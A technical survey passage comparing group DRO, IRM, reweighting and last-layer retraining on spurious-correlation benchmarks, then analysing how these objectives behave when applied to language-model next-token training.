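A simpler way to use group labels is to sample equally from each group, without adjusting group weights during training. When Sagawa and colleagues did this, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than with ERM.

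Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods more thoroughly, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the spurious attribute is mention of a demographic group. Reweighting here means sampling small classes or groups more often, and subsampling means discarding examples until all groups are as small as the smallest.

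| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The best ERM model in Sagawa and colleagues' wider search had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM results were 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA, which accounts for most of group DRO's apparent gain. Compared with this better-tuned baseline, group DRO gains 7 points on CelebA and less than 2 on Waterbirds, where its results had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

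Group subsampling keeps 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet it had the highest score on that dataset. It also trained about seven times as fast as group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every balancing method by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the shortcut affects so few sentence pairs. Subsampling removes the shortcut by discarding 96% of the data, including many examples from which the model could have learned the task, whereas group DRO can make a smaller correction when the shortcut is mild.

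Class reweighting outperformed ERM on all four datasets, even though it uses no group labels in training. This makes sense on CelebA, where only 15% of the people are blond, because a model with few blond examples will tend to predict "not blond" whatever the person's gender. Discarding examples to equalise the classes worked badly. It can remove most of an already small group, and it lowered worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 51.2%.

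### Retraining the last layer

Balancing works almost as well as group DRO on most of these datasets, so it is unclear what group DRO changes inside the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested what an ordinary ERM network had learned. Their ResNet-50, trained on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird type went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

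Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, trains a network with ERM and then replaces only its last layer. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, fitted in minutes on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. For Waterbirds, each balanced set has 532 images, and they average the weights fitted on ten such sets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
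|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| ERM with a retrained last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Retraining the last layer therefore recovers nearly all of group DRO's gains, except for 3 points on MultiNLI. The comparison slightly favours retraining, because the last layer is trained on validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. In Waterbirds, that data includes 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set.

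In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then retrained the last layers of networks trained with group DRO. If group DRO produced better features, these networks should have kept their lead over ERM. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models, apparently because group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer. The exception was a satellite dataset whose validation and test images were newer than its training images.

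On these benchmarks, the gain from group DRO comes almost entirely from how the last layer weights the features. Izmailov and colleagues did not test IRM, but their result is relevant to its premise that the representation itself should drop the unstable cue. Here the representation could keep the background as long as the last layer gave it little weight.

The result depends on features that contain the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of a handwritten digit above a second picture, with the digit as the shortcut. Networks usually learned the second picture as well, even when they ignored it in their predictions. The exception was when the digit correlated perfectly with the label and the second picture was much harder to learn, a photograph of a car or a truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness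 to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images. They found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Good features for Waterbirds are also unusually easy to obtain. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by fitting only a last layer on a ResNet-50 pretrained on general photographs, none of them from Waterbirds. This may explain why 224 images were enough for group subsampling. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of how well a method learns features.

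### Unseen domains

Other benchmarks test models on environments, which researchers in this area call domains, that are missing from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods. One of the datasets, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Another dataset contains the wildlife-camera pictures of Beery and colleagues.

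Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network, the same image augmentation and the same number of tuning attempts, which meant training 45,900 networks. They also applied three rules for choosing among the tuned models. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets:

| Rule for choosing the model | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
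| Accuracy on training domains left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy on data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

No method exceeded ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ERM beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made the comparison. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets DomainBed as evidence that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

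IRM's small lead in the last row comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.7% and IRM 69.0%. This is consistent with the theory, because only Colored MNIST has a cue designed to vary in reliability between domains. In the other datasets, the images look different in each domain but the correct labels follow the same rule. Group DRO had a further disadvantage because its groups were whole domains. As in the example of cows in two countries, a shortcut may still hold in every mixture of such groups.

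Most of DomainBed's datasets involve changes of style that a developer might never meet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect some labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (2020) instead assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including tumour detection in hospitals that supplied no training data, species recognition with new wildlife cameras and star ratings by new reviewers. Neither IRM nor group DRO had a consistent advantage over ERM across these datasets. Methods that excel on synthetic tasks still show substantial gaps on the natural shifts in WILDS, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*

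Group-robust methods clearly help on CivilComments, which is also part of WILDS. The difficulty there is a known spurious attribute whose groups all appear in training. Generalising to a new hospital is a different problem, because reweighting data from the training hospitals does not add images from the new hospital's scanners.

### How to choose the model

The choice of settings often matters more than the choice of method. On Colored MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 51.8% when they chose the model by its accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. ERM scored 52.0% under the same rule. The held-back data also contain the colour shortcut, so this rule favours the models that rely on colour most. They regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

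On the group benchmarks, JTT and similar methods, ERM and group DRO all depended on group labels for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. This average was 65.6% for group DRO with group labels only for training, and 73.5% for ERM with group labels only for validation. When only a few examples can be given group labels, it therefore appears better to label validation data first. Kirichenko and colleagues advise using those labels to train the last layer as well.

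The Waterbirds validation set also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues split its birds evenly between the two backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. With the training set's proportions, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and one bird would change the worst-group accuracy by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on such a set would be noisier.

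### Results with large pretrained models

Better pretraining has since raised ERM's scores more than any of the specialised objectives did. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a large image network, with plain ERM and then retrained its last layer. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, well above that of group DRO with a ResNet-50.

The same has happened on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. A linear classifier trained with ERM on the frozen features of a large CLIP model averaged 98.6% on the four styles, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed. The paper's specialised method helped mid-sized models but added little to the largest ones. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), a smaller CLIP model fine-tuned with ERM averaged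 77.0% over three benchmarks, and an added method raised this to 78.1%.

These scores do not show that CLIP can handle any new domain, because it may well have seen thousands of sketches in pretraining, even though sketches are new to the linear classifier. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that the diversity of domains in the pretraining data is critical and that CLIP still fails on some domains. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), naively applying methods for domain-invariant features to a model like CLIP can make it forget much of what it learned in pretraining. The paper also proposes a harder evaluation with 33 datasets.

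*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes extra pretraining that makes CLIP and a similar model less sensitive to backgrounds. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird appeared on its usual background. With the standard training set, the method did slightly better than last-layer retraining with group labels.

Larger models alone do not seem to solve the problem, though, as the title of *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues. The paper tests models, without further training, on CelebA and on UrbanCars, a harder benchmark in which both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light, are spurious. High scores on Waterbirds can also be fragile. Most of the methods in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lost a notable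 amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest group changed between training and testing.

Direct comparisons of robust training methods still mostly use older networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 and BERT, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and sorts the methods it compares against by whether they use group labels in training, validation or both. The benefit of group DRO is therefore much less clear for a well-tuned large model than for a ResNet-50.

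### Why these tasks suit group-robust training

Group DRO has succeeded most clearly on tasks with two or three labels and one spurious attribute identified in advance. Four or six groups then cover every combination, and even the smallest has enough examples to estimate a loss. Adding attributes quickly increases the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. In CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues crossed five yes-or-no attributes with the two labels to get 64 groups, with about 2,500 photographs each on average. CivilComments records mentions of eight identities, and crossing all of them with the two labels would make 512 groups. Researchers instead use 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label.

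Each input also requires a single answer, which is either right or wrong. A group's loss is then the average loss over its examples, and a shortcut can affect only one decision per input. The code-completion task in *WILDS* has this form too, although its output is text. The model predicts one token of a program from the real code before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The benchmark measures accuracy on the names of classes and methods.

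## How the objectives change when the output is a sequence of tokens

IRM and group DRO both carry over to text generation on paper. A language model classifies the next token again and again, so a developer can put the next-token loss in place of the classification loss and leave the rest of either formula alone. But an answer of 200 tokens contains 200 decisions, most prompts have many good answers, and every token that the model writes becomes part of its next input. These differences change what the group losses and the invariance penalty measure. (Worked examples without a named source are illustrative calculations that do not come from the cited papers.)

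### Groups when the label is a text

Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by pairing labels with spurious attributes, which gave only four or six groups in their main experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible 200-token answers. If every answer were a label, nearly all the groups would be empty and almost none would contain more than one example. Classification has a milder version of this problem, as with the 512 possible groups in CivilComments.

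The usual approach is to define groups without the label and divide the texts more coarsely. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) treats each language pair as a group. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses topics found by automatic clustering. For data without predefined groups, *RobustDebias* (2026) describes an earlier method that derives latent groups from a language model's internal representations of the texts in each batch.

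Coarse groups can stop a model from neglecting a rare language or topic, but a shortcut may hold in every group, as it does in both countries in the cow example. Preventing the model from relying on the shortcut requires groups that separate the texts where it works from the texts where it fails.

Such groups can be defined when one simple property of the answer matters. In the dialogues about greatest common divisors, they can be defined by whether the user is right and whether the assistant agrees. This gives four groups, but the training dialogues that Wichers and colleagues built all fall into one of them. Group DRO cannot put weight on an empty group, so somebody would first have to write dialogues in which the assistant corrects a mistake.

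A second difficulty is that the unwanted attribute may be in the output. Sagawa and colleagues use attributes of the input, such as a background or a negation word, but flattery and needless length are attributes of the output, and grouping by them can backfire. Suppose 5% of the training answers flatter the user, and a developer puts flattering and plain answers in separate groups. A model that seldom flatters has a high loss on the flattering group, so group DRO raises that group's weight. If the answers are otherwise equally predictable, the two losses become equal when the model flatters half the time. A low loss on every group is desirable in ordinary classification, where every group has correct labels, but here one group consists of answers that the developer doesn't want.

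In preference training, a reward model receives the answers as part of its input, and its label is which of two answers people preferred. Answer length is therefore an attribute of the input rather than the output, and a developer can form groups such as "the longer answer won" and "the shorter answer won". Controlled generation also uses classification, with a classifier of an attribute such as toxicity steering the generator. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) applies invariant learning to this classifier.

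Protecting the examples with the highest loss, instead of predefined groups, is risky for text. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and very rare. Minimising the loss on whichever small set of sentences has the highest loss gives all six the same probability, including the ungrammatical one. JTT has a similar weakness with mislabelled images.

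### The invariance penalty for next-token predictions

When a model has several outputs, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of them by the same dummy classifier $w$. The outputs of a language model are the logits $z_v$, one for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the next-token loss as a function of $w$ is

$$\ell(w) = -w z_y + \log \sum_v e^{w z_v}$$

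and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$\ell'(1) = \sum_v p_v z_v - z_y$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. The gradient is therefore the model's expected logit minus the logit of the observed token. IRMv1 averages this difference over all tokens in an environment and squares the result. (The derivation uses only the definition of IRMv1 and does not come from the cited papers.)

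For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the expected logit is 1.58. The gradient is the expected logit minus the logit of the token that comes next, so it is −0.42 for the first token, +0.58 for the second and +1.58 for the third. These values average to zero if the tokens follow this context as often as the model predicts. With two tokens, the average reduces to the $z(p-q)$ of the earlier classification example.

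A logit equals the log probability of its token plus a constant that is the same for every token, and this constant cancels in the difference. The gradient can therefore also be written as

$$\ell'(1) = -\log p_y - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The first term is the next-token loss. The second, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the prediction, which is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. The penalty is zero when the average loss equals the average entropy in each environment, so that the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

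IRMv1 imposes only a weak requirement on a model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Full invariance means that each value of the representation gives the same next-token distribution in every environment. IRMv1 checks a single average per environment, so overconfidence about names can cancel underconfidence about punctuation. The false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found in classification rely on the same kind of cancellation, in examples with only two features.

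In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter test for classifiers, which requires calibration in every environment. If a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill, about 90% of them should be ill in each hospital. Wald and colleagues prove that a binary classifier with this property is invariant across the training environments. They also show that the test finds the correct classifier in a case from Kamath and colleagues where IRMv1 fails. But their definitions cover only binary labels and regression. A language model would need such a check for each token in the vocabulary, and most tokens are too rare for a reliable one. IRM games avoid the gradient penalty by changing the training schedule.

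### One cue in a 200-token answer

In the earlier example with a cue that is right in 80% and 90% of cases, using the cue instead of the stable feature saved 0.140 in loss and gave gradients of ±0.0867. Now suppose this decision concerns only one token of a 200-token answer, such as an opening "Yes" or "No", and the model is perfectly calibrated on the other 199. The table shows what happens to the penalty. (The calculation does not come from the cited papers.)

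| | One-token answer | 200 tokens, loss averaged | 200 tokens, loss summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss saved by the cue | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.140 |
| Gradient in the two environments | ±0.0867 | ±0.00043 | ±0.0867 |
| Squared gradient | 0.0075 | 0.00000019 | 0.0075 |
| λ above which the stable feature has the lower objective | 18.6 | about 3,700 | 18.6 |

Averaging over 200 tokens divides the saving by 200 but the squared gradient by 40,000, so $\lambda$ has to be 200 times as large. For answers of 2,000 tokens, $\lambda$ would have to be about 37,000. A penalty weight tuned on short answers is therefore too small for long ones.

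Classification has the same problem when few examples contain the cue. The arithmetic is identical if the cue appears in one picture out of 200 and the model is calibrated on the others. Consistent with this, Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did best relative to ERM when most examples contained the cue. In long answers, it is probably normal for a cue to affect only a small fraction of the decisions.

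Summing the token losses restores the signal, but it also sums small calibration errors at other tokens. If each of the other 199 tokens has a gradient of 0.001, they contribute 0.199 in total, more than twice as much as the cue. The total gradients are then 0.286 and 0.112, and the cue accounts for only 0.0075 of the mean penalty of 0.047. Averaging does not avoid this, because it shrinks the cue's gradient and the errors by the same factor. When all answers have the same length, averaging with a given $\lambda$ is equivalent to summing with $\lambda/200$.

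Errors on other tokens can even hide the cue completely. In the environment where the cue makes the model overconfident, a gradient of −0.00044 on each of the other tokens brings the total gradient to zero, and a gradient of +0.00044 does the same in the other environment. If the logits have a variance of 1 under the model's own predictions, these adjustments add a total of about 0.00002 to the loss, while the cue reduces it by 0.140. However, the model has to behave differently in the two environments, so the text must contain some sign of which environment it comes from.

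Sampling noise is a further obstacle. If each token's gradient varies independently from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, about 130 answers are enough to bring the standard error at the cue's position down to the size of the signal, but the sum over all 200 tokens requires about 27,000. Multiplying gradients from two independent batches, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, removes the bias in the squared gradient but not this noise.

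A separate penalty for each position would help if the decision always comes at the same place, as with an opening "Yes" or "No". Squaring the gradients before adding them up reduces the contribution of the 199 small errors to 0.0002, while the cue still contributes 0.0075. But if the decision is equally likely to come at any of the 200 positions, each position's gradient averages only 0.0867/200. The squares then add up to 1/200 of 0.0075, and the required $\lambda$ is again about 3,700.

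A developer could instead apply a separate penalty for each kind of token, such as all pronouns or all words that give a verdict. But the developer would then need to know which words the shortcut affects, and IRM was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Text that reveals its source

Kamath and colleagues explain that the invariance condition compares environments only at values of the representation that occur in more than one environment. If the representation reveals the source of each text, no value is shared between environments, so any predictor satisfies the condition.

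The two-feature example shows the consequence. Suppose the model can recognise the environment from the formatting. It can then give the cue a confidence of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, which is exactly right in both. (These figures do not come from the cited papers either.)

| Predictor | Mean loss | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature alone | 0.562 | 0 |
| Cue alone, source unknown | 0.423 | 0.0075 |
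| Cue alone, source known | 0.413 | 0 |
| Cue and stable feature, source known | 0.346 | 0 |

The last predictor has a lower loss than the stable feature and no penalty, so its IRMv1 objective is lower for any $\lambda$. It would still fail in a new environment where the cue is usually misleading. The calibration test of Wald and colleagues doesn't rule it out either, since its predicted probabilities are calibrated in both training environments.

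Sources of text are often easy to recognise. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify where a passage came from. For six sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, it was right 98.25% of the time. Accuracy was 74.8% on three datasets of general web text, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, against 33.3% for guessing, even though all three come from the same web archive and went through similar filtering. On C4 and FineWeb alone, accuracy was about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

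Identifying the environment with 88% accuracy weakens the penalty but does not cancel it, because some overlap remains. Suppose the model in the two-feature example has this accuracy, with errors equally common in both directions, and adjusts its confidence in the cue accordingly. The squared gradient then falls from 0.0075 to 0.0014, and $\lambda$ must exceed about 104, instead of 18.6, for the stable feature to have the lower objective.

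The source of an image can be recognisable too, as with the metal tokens on the X-ray scans. Kamath and colleagues point out that Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample also depends on environments that barely overlap. Text is awkward because the most natural divisions into environments are also the easiest to recognise. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) suggest encyclopedias, news and social media as environments, and these differ in vocabulary, format and subject as well as in their spurious correlations.

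In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two ways to handle inputs that are disjoint across environments. The first is to transform the inputs so that their features cover the same range in every environment. The second is to assume that the classifier on top of the representation is simple, for instance linear, so that a rule that fits each environment separately might also hold between them. This assumption helps little in IRMv1, because the representation $\Phi$ is the whole network and can combine the cue with the source before the dummy classifier is applied.

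Removing the signs of a text's source is also difficult. Mansour and Heckel stripped line breaks, lists and other formatting from C4 and FineWeb, and their classifier still identified the source with 72.4% accuracy. Rewriting every passage with another language model lowered accuracy to between 66.0% and 83.2%, depending on how much freedom the instructions allowed. A cleaner solution is to build both environments from the same texts and change only the suspected cue, but this requires identifying the cue first.

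Plain ERM on varied data is a simpler alternative. Mansour and Heckel trained one small model on each of seven web datasets and another on an equal mixture, with the same total amount of text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the mixture model had a perplexity of 42.7, compared with 44.6 for the best single-dataset model. On Paloma, a broader benchmark, the figures were 41.2 and 42.2. These gains are small and don't show whether the model relies less on any particular shortcut, but training on the mixture required no penalty or choice of $\lambda$.

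### Losses that cannot reach zero

A good image classifier can get close to zero loss in every group if the labels are clean, but a language model can't, because many different words could reasonably come next. Its lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the text, which varies between kinds of text.

Suppose that group A has an average loss of 3.05 and an entropy of 3.0, while group B has a loss of 1.5 and an entropy of 1.0. Group DRO concentrates on A because its loss is higher. But a perfect model could reduce A's loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for B.

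In practice the weights move gradually, which softens the problem without solving it. As *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, updating group weights exponentially amounts to minimising a smooth version of the worst-group loss:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_g e^{\eta L_g}$$

Each group's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta L_g}$. With $\eta = 1$, group A gets 82% of the weight and group B 18%.

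Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with topics. When they applied a robust objective to the ordinary loss, their models concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the loss of the best possible model for the topic:

$$\ell(x, z; \theta) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $x$ is a sentence, $z$ is its topic and $p_\theta$ is the language model. The average of this quantity over a topic is an excess loss, which measures how far the model is from the topic's true distribution of sentences. In the example, the excess loss is 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, so the smooth weights become 39% and 61%.

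Nobody knows the true distribution, so the baseline has to come from another model. Oren and colleagues use one simple model per topic, which predicts each word from the word before it. These models are far from the best possible, but this does no harm if their losses are too high by the same amount on every topic. With baselines of 3.6 for A and 1.6 for B, both 0.6 too high, the excess losses are −0.55 and −0.10, so B's is still higher. If the simple model were much worse on B, the baselines might be 3.4 and 2.2. The excess losses would then be −0.35 and −0.70, and training would concentrate on A again.

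Regression has the same problem, as in the earlier example with two noise levels, and a classifier of blurred photographs might have it too. Arjovsky and colleagues also discuss baselines for it. One choice is the variance of the target in each environment, so that training maximises the smallest share of variance explained. Text differs mainly in that every group has a substantial minimum loss.

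That minimum also has the advantage of guarding against the zero training loss that caused problems for group DRO with image classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on robust optimisation studied models that cannot approach zero training loss, such as the language models of Oren and colleagues. Repeated fine-tuning on a small set of answers could bring the problem back, since a large model can memorise them.

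The IRMv1 gradient differs from excess loss because it subtracts the entropy of the model's own predictions from the loss, rather than the entropy of the text. If the model's loss in group B is 1.5 and its predictions there also have an average entropy of 1.5, the gradient is zero even though the excess loss is 0.5. A model can therefore have zero penalty on a group it has not learned well.

### Prefixes that the model has written itself

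All these losses use teacher forcing, so in training the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the reference text, whereas in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. None of the losses measures this mismatch, which is called exposure bias. Image classifiers do not have it, and no division of the reference texts into environments represents it.

Teacher forcing can make a serious failure look minor. Suppose the reference answer in a group of dialogues begins with "No" and continues for another 199 tokens, on which the model has an average loss of 0.5. If the model gives the opening "No" a probability of 0.95, its average loss over the whole answer is 0.498. If it gives "No" a probability of 0.05 and "Yes" the rest, the loss rises only to 0.512, because the model still predicts the remaining tokens with the reference "No" in front of them. When sampling its own answers,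 the second model would begin with "Yes" 95% of the time and then probably argue for the wrong conclusion. Minimising the worst-group loss may therefore do little for worst-group accuracy.

Errors can also build up gradually. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared a model's loss on real text with the entropy of its predictions as it generated text. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text, while the corresponding figure for its long generations was 61.2. The paper also proved that, in the worst case, a small error per step does little to limit the error in long generations. In the version of this result given in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), an error of $\varepsilon$ allows the entropy at step $t$ to deviate from the loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$.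 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.11 at the first step and 1.01 at the hundredth.

This comparison has the same form as the IRMv1 gradient, which is also a loss minus an entropy. IRMv1 computes both terms on reference prefixes, whereas these studies compute the entropy on prefixes the model generated itself. A model could therefore have zero IRMv1 penalty in every training environment and still drift when it generates text.

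Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with four model families of up to about 70 billion parameters. On Wikipedia passages and short stories, entropy rose as generation went on, and larger models were hardly better. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 on programming problems. At those rates, halving the error would take a model about ten times as large for code and about a million times as large for ordinary text. Newer model families improved somewhat faster with size than older ones.

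Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are responsible. A model has to give some probability to a very large number of them, and when it produces one, it continues from an unfamiliar prefix. Rare tokens make up a smaller share of code than of prose, which would explain the difference between the two.

Not all the evidence shows that the damage grows. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) separates the claim that generated prefixes hurt later text from the claim that the harm grows with length. On the paper's measure of harm, where 1 means no harm, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text scored between 0.999 and 1.008 at prefix lengths of 20 to 60 tokens. These experiments used short continuations, whereas Cao and colleagues generated up to 1,024 tokens, so the results are compatible. Gradual drift may have little effect on short answers, though a wrong first word can still ruin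 them.

Developers usually limit drift by excluding unlikely tokens during generation, which makes the text more reliable but less varied. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, further training to follow instructions, also lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text. The largest tuned models even had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in theory be calibrated without raising this loss by predicting the future entropy of each possible continuation, but their procedure is impractical.

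None of these remedies identifies which of the model's own confident continuations rely on a shortcut. That requires scoring answers the model has written, as preference training with a reward model does. A group loss can then reflect the quality of the whole answer, so a wrong opening "Yes" no longer counts as only one token in 200. But the result depends on the reward, which may itself rely on shortcuts.

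### Correct predictions and unwanted behaviour

When an image classifier labels a cow on sand "camel", the prediction is both wrong and unwanted. A language model can make an unwanted prediction that still matches its training label, because that label is whatever the writer put next. Peyrard and colleagues use "biases" for correlations that people do not want in a model, whether or not they are spurious in the available text.

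One example is a sentence with a missing word, "___ is the best doctor", for which existing models give "he" a much higher score than "she". Suppose that 70% of such sentences in all available text have "he". A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 then predicts correctly and has the lowest possible loss. It will also do well on new text with the same proportions. But a developer may not want an assistant to assume that doctors are men, and an assistant that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time instead of 70% of the time.

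IRM keeps a stereotyped correlation, such as the one between "doctor" and "he", if it is equally strong in every environment, because the method relies on differences between environments, as Grunenwald and colleagues stress. Peyrard and colleagues therefore propose choosing the environments so that the unwanted correlation is missing from one of them. In "___ is the best doctor, she is great!", the later "she" should still determine the missing pronoun. This link holds in every environment, so IRM can keep the grammatical rule and drop the stereotype. But the developer then decides which correlation to remove, whereas IRM was originally meant to discover which correlations are unstable.

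Group DRO can remove the stereotype more directly. With the sentences grouped by pronoun, the group losses are 0.36 for "he" and 1.20 for "she". Both become 0.69 when the model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5. The same calculation made a model flatter half its users. The result is good for pronouns because both answers are acceptable, and bad for flattery because only one is, but the losses don't distinguish the two cases.

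Preference data can also have this problem. If the raters who compare answers tend to favour agreement, as in Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy, a reward model that favours agreement predicts their choices correctly. Robust training could stop a reward model from relying on agreement where the raters do not, but if every group of raters shares this tendency, lowering the worst-group loss means reproducing it more accurately.

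Classifiers face the same difficulty when their labels record judgements that nobody wants to repeat, such as past hiring decisions that favoured men. A model that predicts those decisions perfectly in every environment and every group would still discriminate. Fixing this requires changing the labels or the reward, because IRM and group DRO both take them as given.

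## Language models trained with invariance objectives

The most direct attempt to train a language model for invariance uses IRM games instead of the IRMv1 penalty, which is hard to apply to long answers. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) introduced IRM games for classifiers in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*.

### IRM games

Each environment has its own classifier $w^e$ on top of a shared representation, and every prediction uses the average of all $n$ classifiers:

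$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w^e$$

Training updates the environments' classifiers in turn. In the cow example, it first changes only country A's classifier to lower the loss of the averaged prediction on country A's pictures, then does the same for country B. The process ends when no environment's loss would fall if only its own classifier changed. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

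At an equilibrium, the averaged classifier satisfies the IRM constraint. If some other classifier $w'$ had a lower loss in environment $e$, setting that environment's own classifier to $n w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$ would make the average exactly $w'$ and lower the loss, so the original classifiers would not be at equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is optimal in every environment, changing one environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's loss, so the classifiers are at equilibrium. The equivalence also holds for nonlinear models, provided that any sum or multiple of permitted classifiers is also permitted.

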